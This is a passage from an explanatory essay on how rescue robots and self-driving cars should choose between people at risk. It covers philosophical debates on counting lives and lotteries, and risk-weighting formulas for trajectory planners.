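This does not show that counting lives is a bad policy. The programs that diverted freely predicted events only up to the moment when they would pick up the extra victim, and they scored 50 points for having that person on board. If the detour meant that the assigned victim's time ran out later, their calculations left out that death. A program that estimated survivors for the whole mission would have included it. The e-puck had a similar defect, since its predictions did not account for what it would do half a second later.

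The rule about hazards also reduced rescues when entering a hazardous square added no time. The deontic program failed to rescue the assigned victim in about 19 per cent more of the scenarios than the amoral program did. In a second version, each hazardous square took five extra units of time, and the deontic program did better, rescuing 81.3 per cent of assigned victims compared with the amoral program's 72.6 per cent.

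### From the arena to a real rescue

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, told a workshop that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably would not be for some years. The laboratory robots relied on overhead cameras to track everyone, and the e-puck's simulation ran on a laptop outside the robot. The e-puck's map was fixed in advance, so the robot could not have responded if the hole had moved. A robot in a flooded river would first have to find the people, and might mistake one for debris.

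In all of these tests, a rescue worked if the rescuer arrived in time, so the people did not have different chances of surviving it. The tests therefore examine whether a robot can carry out a choice between two people, but leave out the film's comparison of a 45 per cent chance of survival with an 11 per cent chance. *SEED-SET* (2026) simulated a drone that must choose between examining a fire further and spraying it at once. This is closer to a decision under partial information, but the drone was protecting burning assets, not people.

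The harm was also simulated. An e-puck is not damaged by entering a virtual square, and the researchers chose the score of 4 for a collision. A bump that turns an e-puck aside might knock a person into the hole. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) warns against presenting measurements such as force or displacement as direct evidence about human injury.

People also respond to a rescuer in ways that H and H2 did not. In the simulated rescues of *PA-SaR* (2026), victims may wait, look for an exit, move towards other victims or follow the nearest robot. This makes their movements harder to predict but gives the robot more options. If Ben can follow the robot to safety while it carries Ann, it may not have to choose between them.

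## Whether numbers and chances should decide

Winfield and colleagues would not program their robot to prefer one of two people, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds. But philosophers disagree even about a case that looks easier, in which a rescuer can save either five people or one. Most people would save the five, as Asimov's robots do when they decide by numbers, but the philosopher John Taurek argued that nobody is obliged to. The choice between Spooner and Sarah involves only one person on each side, but a very similar dispute arises over whether the robot should save him because his chance of survival is 45 per cent and hers is 11.

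### Taurek's coin toss

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined that he owned a drug that six strangers needed to stay alive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It makes no sense to call an outcome worse without saying for whom it is worse, or for what purpose.
2. If the five die, each loses his own life, and his loss is no greater because four others die too.
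3. So nobody loses more if the five die than David loses if he dies.
4. The owner of the drug therefore has no reason to prefer the five, unless he has promised it to them or has some other special obligation.
5. Equal concern for all six people means giving each the same chance. A coin toss gives each of them 50 per cent.

Taurek said he would toss a coin even to choose between saving fifty people and saving one. If six equally valuable objects were in a burning house, he would save five rather than the sixth, because five are worth more to him than one. He thought that people who count lives treat human beings like these objects, whereas he cared about a person's death because of what that person loses.

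He also had an argument for people who disagreed with him about numbers. Many of them would allow him to give the drug to David instead of the five if David were his friend. But liking David would be no excuse if he had promised the drug to the five, or if he were an army doctor and they were soldiers in his care. A genuine duty to save the five should be just as hard to escape, so if he may save David just because he likes him, he has no such duty.

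### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that the permission to save a friend depends on who is choosing. Morality may excuse us from a duty if fulfilling it would mean losing someone we love, but a stranger who would lose nothing either way has no such excuse. Taurek rejected this distinction, which led him to the odd conclusion that, since a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, a third person may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die.

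This reply matters for robots because a robot like the NS-4 has no friend in the water and gives up nothing by going to the larger group. Lawlor (2006) added in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that an action can be permissible without being the best, so saving the five could still be better even if Taurek may save David.

Parfit also defended adding up losses. Taurek had said that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Parfit agreed that nobody feels the total, but he thought the headaches could together still be as bad as the migraine. Someone who expects fifty headaches over the years can sensibly think them worse than one migraine, even though she will never have all fifty at once. Parfit argued that if adding headaches together makes sense within one life, it also makes sense across several.

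Parfit also offered a way to add losses without letting enough headaches outweigh a death. He suggested that perhaps we should prevent one very great harm before any number of much smaller ones, because the urgency of a person's claim does not always match how bad the outcome is. The number of people could still matter when each of them faces the same harm. A robot could then refuse to let someone die to prevent any number of headaches, and still save five people rather than one.

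Taurek thought that saving the larger group failed to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit thought the opposite: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, likewise held that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes decide the matter.

### Breaking the tie

These replies will not persuade someone who denies that five deaths are worse than one. So the philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon looked for an argument that starts from what each person could say on their own behalf.

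Suppose the robot can save either Ann or Ben and is about to toss a coin. It then notices Cara in the water next to Ben, close enough to save with him. If it tosses the coin anyway, Cara can object that her life has made no difference, since the robot would have done the same if she had not been there. Her claim should therefore break the tie, and the robot should save Ben and Cara.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this adds claims together after all. Cara's claim is only as strong as Ann's, so by itself it would justify no more than a coin toss. It defeats Ann's only because Ben's claim already balances hers. Ann therefore loses to Ben's and Cara's claims combined, although neither is stronger than her own.

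Saunders, in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, found another difficulty. If the rule is to save the larger group, some people still make no difference. With three people on one side and one on the other, the robot would still save the three if a second person joined the smaller side. Scanlon could reply that the new person would have mattered if the numbers had been different. But a defender of the coin toss could say the same about Cara, who would have mattered if Ben had not been there.

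Kamm's second argument starts from the premise that it is worse if Ben and Cara die than if only Ben dies. Ann's life counts the same as Ben's, so we can replace Ben with Ann in the second case. It follows that it is worse if Ben and Cara die than if Ann dies. Lawlor pointed out that Taurek can reject the premise. If Ben were beyond help, Taurek would save Cara because that is better for her, without having to say that two deaths are worse than one.

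So the tie-breaking argument does not refute someone who starts out denying that numbers count, but it does show that equal treatment can mean more than an equal chance. Cara's complaint is reasonable, and any defence of a plain coin toss against it would seem weak to Ben and Ann too.

### Lotteries that favour the larger group

A weighted lottery gives Cara an answer and still gives Ann a chance. It is a random choice in which some people or groups are more likely to be picked than others, and each person who joins a side changes the odds. When Cara joins Ben, the chance that their side is picked rises from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3. It rises to 3 in 4 if another person joins them, and falls to 3 in 5 if someone then joins Ann.

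The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness helps to explain the appeal of lotteries. He held that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann and Ben have equal claims and the robot can save only one of them, the only perfectly fair outcome is to save neither. Broome did not recommend this, because fairness is not all that matters. A lottery is a compromise that saves one person and gives each an equal chance, which partly substitutes for satisfying their claims equally. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, also described an equal chance as a surrogate for an equal claim.

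Jens Timmermann proposed a lottery for unequal groups in *The individualist lottery* (2004). Each person gets one lot, and the rescuer goes to the person whose lot comes up. If others are close enough to save along with the winner, the rescuer saves them too. If five people are in one place and one is in another, the rescuer could throw a die and go to the lone person only if it shows a particular number.

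The philosopher Iwao Hirose objected that the same reasoning could favour the smaller group. Suppose the robot draws lots for who will be left behind, with Ann on one side and Ben and Cara on the other. If drawing either Ben or Cara requires it to abandon both, Ann has a 2 in 3 chance of being saved.

Saunders replied with a two-stage draw. If the robot first draws Ann as the person to leave, it saves Ben and Cara. If it draws Ben, Cara has not yet lost, so the robot draws again between her and Ann. If Ann loses the second draw, the robot goes to Cara and should save Ben too, since he is right there. Ann has a 1 in 3 chance of being saved, and Ben and Cara each have a 2 in 3 chance, the same as in an ordinary weighted lottery.

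Lawlor's main worry was that a lottery can require a rescuer to save one person and let a million die, when the rescuer could have saved the million without holding a lottery. Defenders of lotteries accept this possibility because the one person has a chance of being saved only if they can win.

The average loss of life is smaller than the example suggests. With one person against *N*, a lottery weighted by group size saves (*N*² + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1) people on average. That is less than one life short of *N*, even if *N* is a million, because the lottery so rarely picks the one person over the larger group. A coin toss between one person and a million would save about half a million fewer people on average than choosing the million. Still, the lottery's small average loss would not comfort a rescuer who had to leave a million people behind because of the draw.

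Another objection to weighted lotteries comes from Adams, who argued in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* that even the most plausible version fails to treat each person with equal moral respect. Defenders of these lotteries therefore cannot assume that giving everyone some chance is enough to respect them equally.

### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Taurek himself allowed numbers to count in one kind of case. A volcano threatens an island with many people at its north end and a few at its south end, and a Coast Guard captain can reach only one end in time. Taurek conceded that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to the islanders, and if none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have agreed beforehand to save as many people as possible, because that would give each the best chance of rescue.

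In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley imagines that the Joker has three hostages and will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Batman can save one group, and the Joker will kill the other. Before the division, each hostage has a 2 in 3 chance of living if Batman always saves the pair, but only a 1 in 2 chance if he tosses a coin. The coin therefore lowers the chances of all three, including the one who will end up alone.

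A weighted lottery has the same defect when chance has already decided who is in which group. In Saunders's example, five people are on a ship that breaks up, and four of them happen to reach a lifeboat. Before the wreck, a policy of saving the four gives each person an 80 per cent chance of being saved, while a weighted lottery gives each person 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

But people often know where they will be. Saunders contrasted the shipwreck with a fisherman who always goes out alone while the others always sail as a group. A rule of saving the larger number never helps him at sea. Taurek made the same point about islanders who live permanently in the south, and thought they could ask for a different rule or a smaller share of the cost of the ship. Parfit preferred to change the payment. He argued that if a rescue service will never put David first, the five should pay his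 share rather than toss a coin to decide who is saved.

A robot that a city buys to rescue its residents resembles the Coast Guard ship more than Taurek's private drug. Even on Taurek's view, the city could adopt a rule that counts people, provided the residents have similar prospects of benefiting from it.

### Whether a smaller chance is a weaker claim

Lawlor extended the debate to unequal chances with a case of two drowning men. A rescuer can swim to Smith, with a 10 per cent chance of saving him, or to Jones, with a 20 per cent chance. Taurek never discussed such a case, but Lawlor thought Taurek would have to toss a coin to be consistent. Going to Jones is better for Jones and worse for Smith, and Taurek would not say it is better overall.

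Lawlor disagreed both with the coin toss and with always going to the likelier survivor. He thought that saving people and giving each of them a chance are both valuable, and that the rescuer has to weigh one against the other. He tested this on two more pairs:

- If Smith's chance is 19.9 per cent and Jones's is 20, a coin toss seems reasonable.
- If Smith's chance is 0.01 per cent and Jones's is 99.99, the rescuer should go to Jones.

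Compared with always rescuing the person more likely to survive, tossing a coin loses, on average, half the difference between the two chances. That is one life in every 2,000 rescues for the first pair and one in every two for the second. In the drowning case, the difference is 34 percentage points, so a coin toss would lose about one life in every six crashes. Lawlor did not say how much giving someone a chance is worth, so his view explains why these cases feel different but does not settle what the NS-4 should have done.

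One argument is that Sarah's smaller chance of survival does not weaken her claim to be saved. She stands to lose her life, just as Spooner does, and she needs help at least as much. The 11 per cent measures the robot's chance of saving her, not how much she deserves to be saved.

The opposing argument is that a claim to rescue is a claim to the help a rescuer can provide. If Sarah had no chance of being saved, she would have no claim to have the robot swim to her while Spooner drowned. It would be strange if raising her chance to 0.01 per cent made her claim as strong as his.

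Her case looks different if we think of the percentages as reflecting facts that the robot does not know. Suppose that in each crash it is already settled who would live if rescued, and that Spooner's result has no bearing on Sarah's. A hundred crashes would then divide up roughly as follows:

| Who would live if the robot went to them | Crashes in a hundred |
|---|---|
| Only Spooner | 40 |
| Only Sarah | 6 |
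| Either of them | 5 |
| Neither | 49 |

The robot could save either person in only about five crashes. Their claims are then equal, and a coin toss would save as many people as any other choice. In 46 others, the robot could save only one of them, usually Spooner. It can't tell these crashes apart, so it has to treat them all the same way. Sarah's life matters no less because her chance is smaller, but the robot is less likely to be able to save her.

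This is a good reason to treat a smaller chance as a weaker claim on the robot's effort, but it is less convincing when someone is to blame for the chance being small. If the robot's makers never taught it to free a child from a seat belt, Sarah's family could object that the makers themselves had weakened her claim. The makers should have fixed the robot, but once it is in the water with the skills it has, sending it to Sarah would still save fewer people.

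Philosophers who have studied unequal chances since then have mostly reached conclusions that support saving Spooner. Rivera-López (2008), in *Probabilities in Tragic Choices*, argued that choosing between unequal chances has the same structure as choosing between unequal numbers, and that some form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, offers the most promising answer. Berndt (2011), in *Should the probabilities count?*, argued that coin tosses and lotteries both make probabilities count in a problematic way. She proposed a method that does not add up different people's claims but always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value. If she is right, someone who shares Taurek's objection to adding up claims can still support sending the robot to Spooner.

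### Four rules for the drowning case

The robot could always go to Spooner, toss a coin, or hold a lottery weighted 45 to 11 in his favour. It could also choose the odds so that both people end up with the same chance of living. If it goes to Spooner with probability *s*, this last rule requires

0.45*s* = 0.11(1 − *s*)

so *s* is 0.11 ÷ 0.56, or about 20 per cent.

| Rule | Robot goes to Spooner | Spooner's chance of living | Sarah's chance of living | Expected survivors |
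|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Spooner | 100% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.28 |
| Lottery weighted 45 to 11 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Equal final chances | 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Always trying to save Spooner is fair in Parfit's sense, because each person's survival counts equally and the robot does the most it can for people in general. The comparison includes Sarah's interests, but she gets no chance of living.

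The coin toss gives each of them an equal chance that the robot will come, but Spooner's chance of living remains about four times hers.

The weighted lottery is meant to respect both people's claims in proportion to their strength. If the claim is to a rescue attempt, and its strength depends on the chance of success, 45 to 11 are the right odds. But Spooner's better chance then counts twice, once in the draw and again in the rescue attempt, so he ends up about 17 times as likely to live as Sarah. If Broome's proportions should apply to the chance of living, the coin toss fits better, because it leaves their chances of survival in the ratio 45 to 11.

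Equal final chances would suit someone who thinks that both have the same claim to live and that only survival satisfies it. Perversely, though, this rule requires the robot to go to Sarah more often the smaller her chance of being saved. If a rescue attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of saving her, the robot would go to her about 98 per cent of the time, and each of them would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving. If she could not be saved at all, the robot would still have to go to her every time, and both would die.

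Lawlor considered an even worse way to equalise chances. His rescuer would toss a coin and, if it picked Jones, tie bricks to his own feet to lower Jones's chance of being saved from 20 per cent to Smith's 10. In the drowning case, this would give Spooner and Sarah a chance of 0.055 each. Under the lottery in the table, the robot at least tries its hardest to save whomever it picks, but Spooner's chance falls a lot for a very small gain to Sarah. Compared with always going to Spooner, each of the other three rules in the table lowers his chance by about 4.1 percentage points for each point that Sarah gains. Tying on the bricks would lower it by about 7.2.

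People agreeing on a rule in advance would also have reason to favour trying to save Spooner. Suppose every conflict had the film's figures and people were equally likely to be in either position. Always trying to save the stronger person would give everybody a 22.5 per cent chance of living, compared with 14 per cent for the coin toss and 9 per cent for equal final chances. The first rule would still be better for anyone who expected to be the stronger person in more than about a fifth of conflicts.

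A person with a lasting illness might always be the weaker one, like the fisherman who always sails alone, and so could reasonably refuse to sign. This objection doesn't apply to children in general, because most will grow up and spend many more years as adults. But Sarah died before she could benefit from the bargain as an adult.

### Ties and near-ties

If Ann and Ben have exactly the same chance, choosing between them at random does not lower the chance of saving a life. Parfit agreed that a coin toss is worthwhile when the choice is between one life and another, since something is gained and nothing is lost. He thought the case for tossing was outweighed when the choice was between one life and five.

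Kamm thought that some differences should not break a tie between two lives. If a rescuer could either save Ann or save Ben and also cure a bystander's sore throat, Ann should not lose her chance of rescue because of the sore throat. If Ben's chance of survival is a tenth of a percentage point higher than Ann's, there is more reason to count that difference, because it is at least part of his own chance of living. But it is hard to tell Ann's family that so small a difference decided who was saved, especially if the robot's estimates are often wrong by five points.

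Asimov's later robots pick at random only when two courses of action are exactly equal, and precise estimates almost never show them to be. A robot could instead toss a coin whenever the estimates differ by less than a set margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, it would save on average at most 2.5 fewer lives per hundred conflicts than if it always followed the estimates, assuming they were right. The loss would be smaller if the differences were mostly errors.

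A fixed margin, however, would give someone 4.9 points behind an even chance of rescue and someone 5.1 points behind no chance. The robot could instead gradually reduce the odds of rescuing the person less likely to survive, from 50 per cent in a tie to zero at a gap of 10 points. Compared with always saving the person more likely to survive, this would lose at most an average of 1.25 more lives in a hundred conflicts, at a gap of 5 points. Neither rule would help Sarah, who was 34 points behind.

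When groups are large, Lawlor's two values can instead favor tossing a coin. He thought a rescuer might reasonably do so between a million people and a million and one, although an extra life is at stake. The coin gives a million people a chance they would otherwise lack. With one against two, it gives only one person such a chance, so the extra life weighs more heavily against it. What counts as a near-tie therefore depends on how many people would otherwise have no chance, as well as on the difference in group size.

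### Explaining a random choice to the person left behind

In a tie, a robot has some advantages over a human rescuer in drawing lots. It can make the draw in far less than a second, while a lifeguard who stopped to find a coin would lose time that both swimmers needed. Saunders valued lotteries partly because they keep out unjust influences, and a robot could keep a record showing that nobody's looks or money affected the result. People might still find it callous of a machine to draw lots for their lives.

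Letting circumstances settle a tie is less safe than holding a deliberate lottery. The simulated robot that kept people away from lava, for example, might have left the same person behind in every tie. Saunders saw a reason to prefer deliberate lotteries to "natural" ones like this.

*Good reasons for losers* (2022) sets a stricter condition. The loser is owed a true statement that the result could easily have gone the other way. It is not enough that nobody knew the result beforehand. Many draws that are unpredictable only because we lack information would therefore fail.

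This is a problem for computers, because most of their "random" numbers come from a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number. If the factory had set that starting number, the result of the robot's first draw between Ann and Ben would have been fixed years before they fell in. No one could truthfully tell Ben's family that he might easily have won. The designers could fix this by taking the numbers from physical noise in the robot's circuits. The record of the draw would then show that it was fair, and the program might well pick Ben if it were run again.

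A random choice gets harder to justify as the gap between the two chances grows. If the NS-4 had tossed a coin and gone to Sarah, Spooner's family could object that it had given up a 45 per cent chance of saving him for an 11 per cent chance of saving her. Under the rule the robot followed, Sarah's family would be told that it would never have chosen her in such a crash. With a lottery weighted by the chances of survival, the robot's makers could tell them that she had about one chance in five of being picked. Compared with the robot's rule, that lottery would save about two more girls like Sarah over a hundred such crashes, but about nine more people like Spooner would die.

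## Dividing risk between people on the road

A company that programs self-driving cars makes its choice in advance for every car it sells, unlike a robot that draws lots between Ann and Ben in a single emergency. The company's choice applies mostly in ordinary traffic where nobody will get hurt. Formulas that compare people's chances are more developed for self-driving cars than anywhere else in machine ethics, because a car needs some such comparison to drive at all. Its planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, generates many possible trajectories and picks one. Each trajectory gives every person nearby some probability of a collision and some likely severity of injury. Winfield's e-puck did the same on a small scale.

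*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Keeping closer to the truck puts more of the risk on the car's passengers, because the truck is much heavier, while keeping closer to the cyclist puts more of it on her. The car has to be somewhere in the lane, so its software divides the risk between the passengers and the cyclist even if no programmer thought about it.

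### From victims to risks

The early debate about self-driving cars borrowed the trolley problem. The reader has to decide whether a car should run into a group of pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids and the engineer Noah Goodall objected that real traffic involves risk, whereas in these stories everybody knows who will die under each option. A car's sensors are noisy and have a limited range, a parked van may hide a child, and the software can only predict where a cyclist will go. The car can also choose from a continuous range of paths, not just two. The stories usually leave out how the danger arose, which may affect who should bear it.

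A rule for choosing between victims does not help when a car fails to identify what is in front of it. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix (2022) recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little information a car has and how tyres grip. This could mean that cars need no rule for dividing risk. Geisslinger and colleagues replied that the argument fails if the people are at different distances. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop in a straight line and 25 metres if it changes lane. If one pedestrian is 15 metres ahead and another is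 30 metres ahead in the next lane, changing lane spares both.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan recast the dilemma in statistical terms. Suppose that driving slightly closer to cyclists raises the chance of hitting one from 1 to 2 in ten million per pass. No cyclist would notice the difference, but over ten billion passes it adds 1,000 collisions. The designers still influence how many cyclists and passengers get hurt, though not which ones. In 2017, the German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others, but it accepted programming that reduces the number of victims if it relies on forecast probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

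In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling rejected four arguments for ignoring the simpler dilemmas, including the claim that they will not happen. These dilemmas can at least expose a bad rule before anyone installs it, and Keeling had already tested one proposed rule this way.

### Leben's algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed the rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). John Rawls imagined people agreeing on the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. He thought they would choose by the version of maximin that compares people, and make the worst-off as well off as possible.

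A blog post, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), sets out how Leben applied this to a car:

1. List every person's probability of survival under every action.
2. Find the lowest probability for each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If several actions tie, set the tied figure aside and compare the next lowest.
5. If nothing separates the actions, choose one at random.

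Leben added the last two steps, which do not appear in Rawls's writings. Suppose a car carrying a passenger cannot stop in time and has three options.

| Action | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.05 |
| Swerve left | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Swerve right | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

The lowest figure is 0.30 for braking, 0.30 for swerving left and 0.25 for swerving right, so swerving right is ruled out. Braking and swerving left tie, but the next lowest figure is 0.80 for braking and 0.90 for swerving left, so the car swerves left. A car that maximised expected survivors would swerve right. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a rule of never leaving the car's course as Kantian, and a car that followed it would hit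 the pedestrian.

In the drowning case, Leben's algorithm makes the same choice as the NS-4. Whichever person the robot leaves has no chance of surviving, so the lowest chance is zero for both rescues. The algorithm then compares the chances of the person rescued, which are 0.45 for Spooner and 0.11 for Sarah, and sends the robot to Spooner.

But a small change in the odds can change this result. Suppose Spooner has a 1 per cent chance of getting out alone and Sarah has none. The lowest chance is Sarah's zero if the robot goes to Spooner, and Spooner's 1 per cent if it goes to Sarah. The robot therefore goes to Sarah, although this cuts the expected number of survivors from 0.45 to 0.12. Under the NS-4's rule, it would go to Sarah only if Spooner's unaided chance exceeded 34 per cent.

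### Objections to helping the worst-off first

The blog post's example has the same feature. A car can slow down and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 5 per cent chance of living, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger a 1 per cent chance. In each case, the others have a 99 per cent chance. Leben's algorithm compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent and sends the car into the pedestrians, although this gives 1.19 expected survivors and swerving gives 3.97. If the 5 and 1 per cent chances were swapped, the car would hit the wall.

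Keeling argued in 2018 that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one action gives each of five people a 2 per cent chance of living, and another gives one of them a 1 per cent chance and the other four a 99 per cent chance. Leben's car would choose the first action because it raises one person's chance from 1 to 2 per cent, even though it would probably kill everybody.

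Leben had anticipated such complaints. He answered that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that the results look less odd to people who do not know which position they will occupy. The first answer is true, but it does not show that these particular results are tolerable. The second seems to count against him, because someone equally likely to be any of the five people in the blog post's example has a 24 per cent chance of living if the car slows down and a 79 per cent chance if it swerves. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar argument against Rawls, who replied that people behind the veil do not know the odds of occupying each position. That may be reasonable when choosing the basic institutions of a society, but here the car has counted one passenger and four pedestrians, so the odds can be worked out.

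The algorithm also compares only chances of survival. If one action gives a pedestrian a 99 per cent chance of living but is certain to paralyse him, and another gives him a 98 per cent chance of walking away unhurt, the algorithm selects the first. Geisslinger and colleagues said their approach met one of Keeling's challenges because it measures the severity of harm separately from its probability.

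The fourth step raises another difficulty. Suppose a car must hit either one person or five, and anyone it hits will die. If the program sets aside one zero chance of survival at a time from each option, another zero remains only if the car hits the five, so it spares them. This is the usual version of the rule, which economists call leximin. If the program instead deletes every zero at once, only survivors with equal chances remain, and it chooses at random. The choice between saving the larger group and tossing a coin, as Taurek would, then depends on a small detail of the code.

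The algorithm favours whoever is most likely to die, which might tempt people to go without a helmet or a seat belt. Leben thought this worry was overblown because such dilemmas are rare and protection helps in every other crash.

### A formula with five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues concluded that no single principle would do. In their 2021 framework, the risk to a person is

*R* = *p* × *H*

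where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They combined three ways of judging how a trajectory distributes this risk:

- The Bayesian principle minimises total risk. It takes no account of who bears it, so one person may carry nearly all of it.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks. Taken alone, it would prefer two certain deaths to a trajectory on which one person is safe and the other has a 1 per cent chance of a trivial injury.
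- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It would rather do a harm of 0.99 to a whole crowd for certain than run a 1 per cent risk of doing a harm of 1 to one person.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned the framework into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and added two more principles, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

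To estimate harm, the software first calculates how much a collision would change each party's velocity. Each party's change equals the other's share of their combined mass multiplied by their relative speed. If a 1,500 kg car meets a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle at a relative speed of 40 km/h, the cyclist's velocity changes by 37.5 km/h and the car's by only 2.5 km/h. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts this change into a probability of serious injury, using different coefficients for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The researchers chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and they left out damage to property.

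The planner first rules out trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. Among the remaining trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest total penalty, which includes delay and discomfort as well as risk. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the car may still take one, but the planner compares them on risk alone.

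The cost of risk is

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*B* + *w*<sub>E</sub>*E* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M*<sup>γ</sup> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*A*

*B* is the average risk per person, *E* is the average difference between two people's risks, *M* is the worst possible harm to anyone, and each *w* is a weight. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the third term to account for how unlikely most of these harms are. *A* is a discount for responsibility, equal to the sum of everyone's risks after each is multiplied by a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that depends on how far that person is responsible for the danger.

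A road user can be responsible for a collision because they broke a traffic rule, were driving something heavy and fast, or had room to avoid it, as drivers who hit the car in front usually did. Geisslinger and colleagues hoped the discount would deter pedestrians from stepping into the road just because they know the car will stop. They admitted that software can hardly tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing mortal danger.

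They also said that the discount would never give the car a reason to endanger a responsible person for no benefit. The formula as printed in 2022 does not guarantee this. With five road users, the average gives each person's risk a weight of one fifth, but the discount is summed without being divided by five. The risk to someone with a responsibility of one half would therefore have a net weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 across these two terms, so increasing that risk would lower their total. Dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would fix this.

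### How the weights change the trajectory

The example of the car between the cyclist and the truck shows how much the decision depends on the weights. Suppose an obstacle forces the car to choose between three paths. Hitting the cyclist would do her a harm of 0.8, and hitting the truck would do the passenger a harm of 0.5. Nobody is responsible for the danger, and the truck driver is safe.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk (*B*) | Difference (*E*) | Worst harm (*M*) |
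|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 0 | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| In the middle | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Near the truck | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

If only average risk has a weight, the car passes near the cyclist. Giving equality a tenth of that weight moves the car to the middle. If all three weights are equal and γ is 1, the car drives near the truck, because the worst harm is large enough to dominate the sum. Raising γ to 10 shrinks that term and moves the car back to the middle. Equal weights therefore do not give the three principles equal influence. A ceiling of 0.06 on anyone's risk would select the middle path without any weights, since only that path keeps everyone's risk below the ceiling.

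Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open and suggested that society should agree on them. Others disagree about whether to let each owner decide. Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 for one mandatory setting because they thought it would serve everyone's interests better. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that passengers could turn between altruism and egoism, with higher insurance premiums for egoists. Premiums can compensate a cyclist after a crash, but they give her no say beforehand in whether to accept the extra risk.

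Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that most survey respondents thought cars that minimise casualties were the most moral, yet preferred to ride in one that would protect them at all costs. Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany where a car should drive between two road users and found them willing to take some risk themselves to benefit others. The two findings need not conflict, because accepting a slightly higher risk is easier than agreeing to certain death.

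*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) is stricter about equality. If a collision is unavoidable, everyone involved should ideally face the same expected harm, and the car must keep following the traffic code while it looks for a path that achieves this. In the example above, this approach also favours the middle.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios covering cities, country roads and motorways. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight.

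They compared this "ethical" planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so they looked at the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users.

| Group | Ethical planner compared with the standard one | Ethical planner compared with the selfish one |
|---|---|---|
| People in the automated car | Lower risk | Similar, with a small shift of risk towards them |
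| Everyone else on the road | Lower risk | Lower risk |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people | Lower risk | Lower risk, with the clearest improvement |

Vulnerable people gained more than the car's occupants lost, though they still bore higher risks because a collision hurts them more. This is what the formula should do, so the result is encouraging. But the planner was minimising risks calculated by its own model, so lower calculated risks mainly show that the software works as intended.

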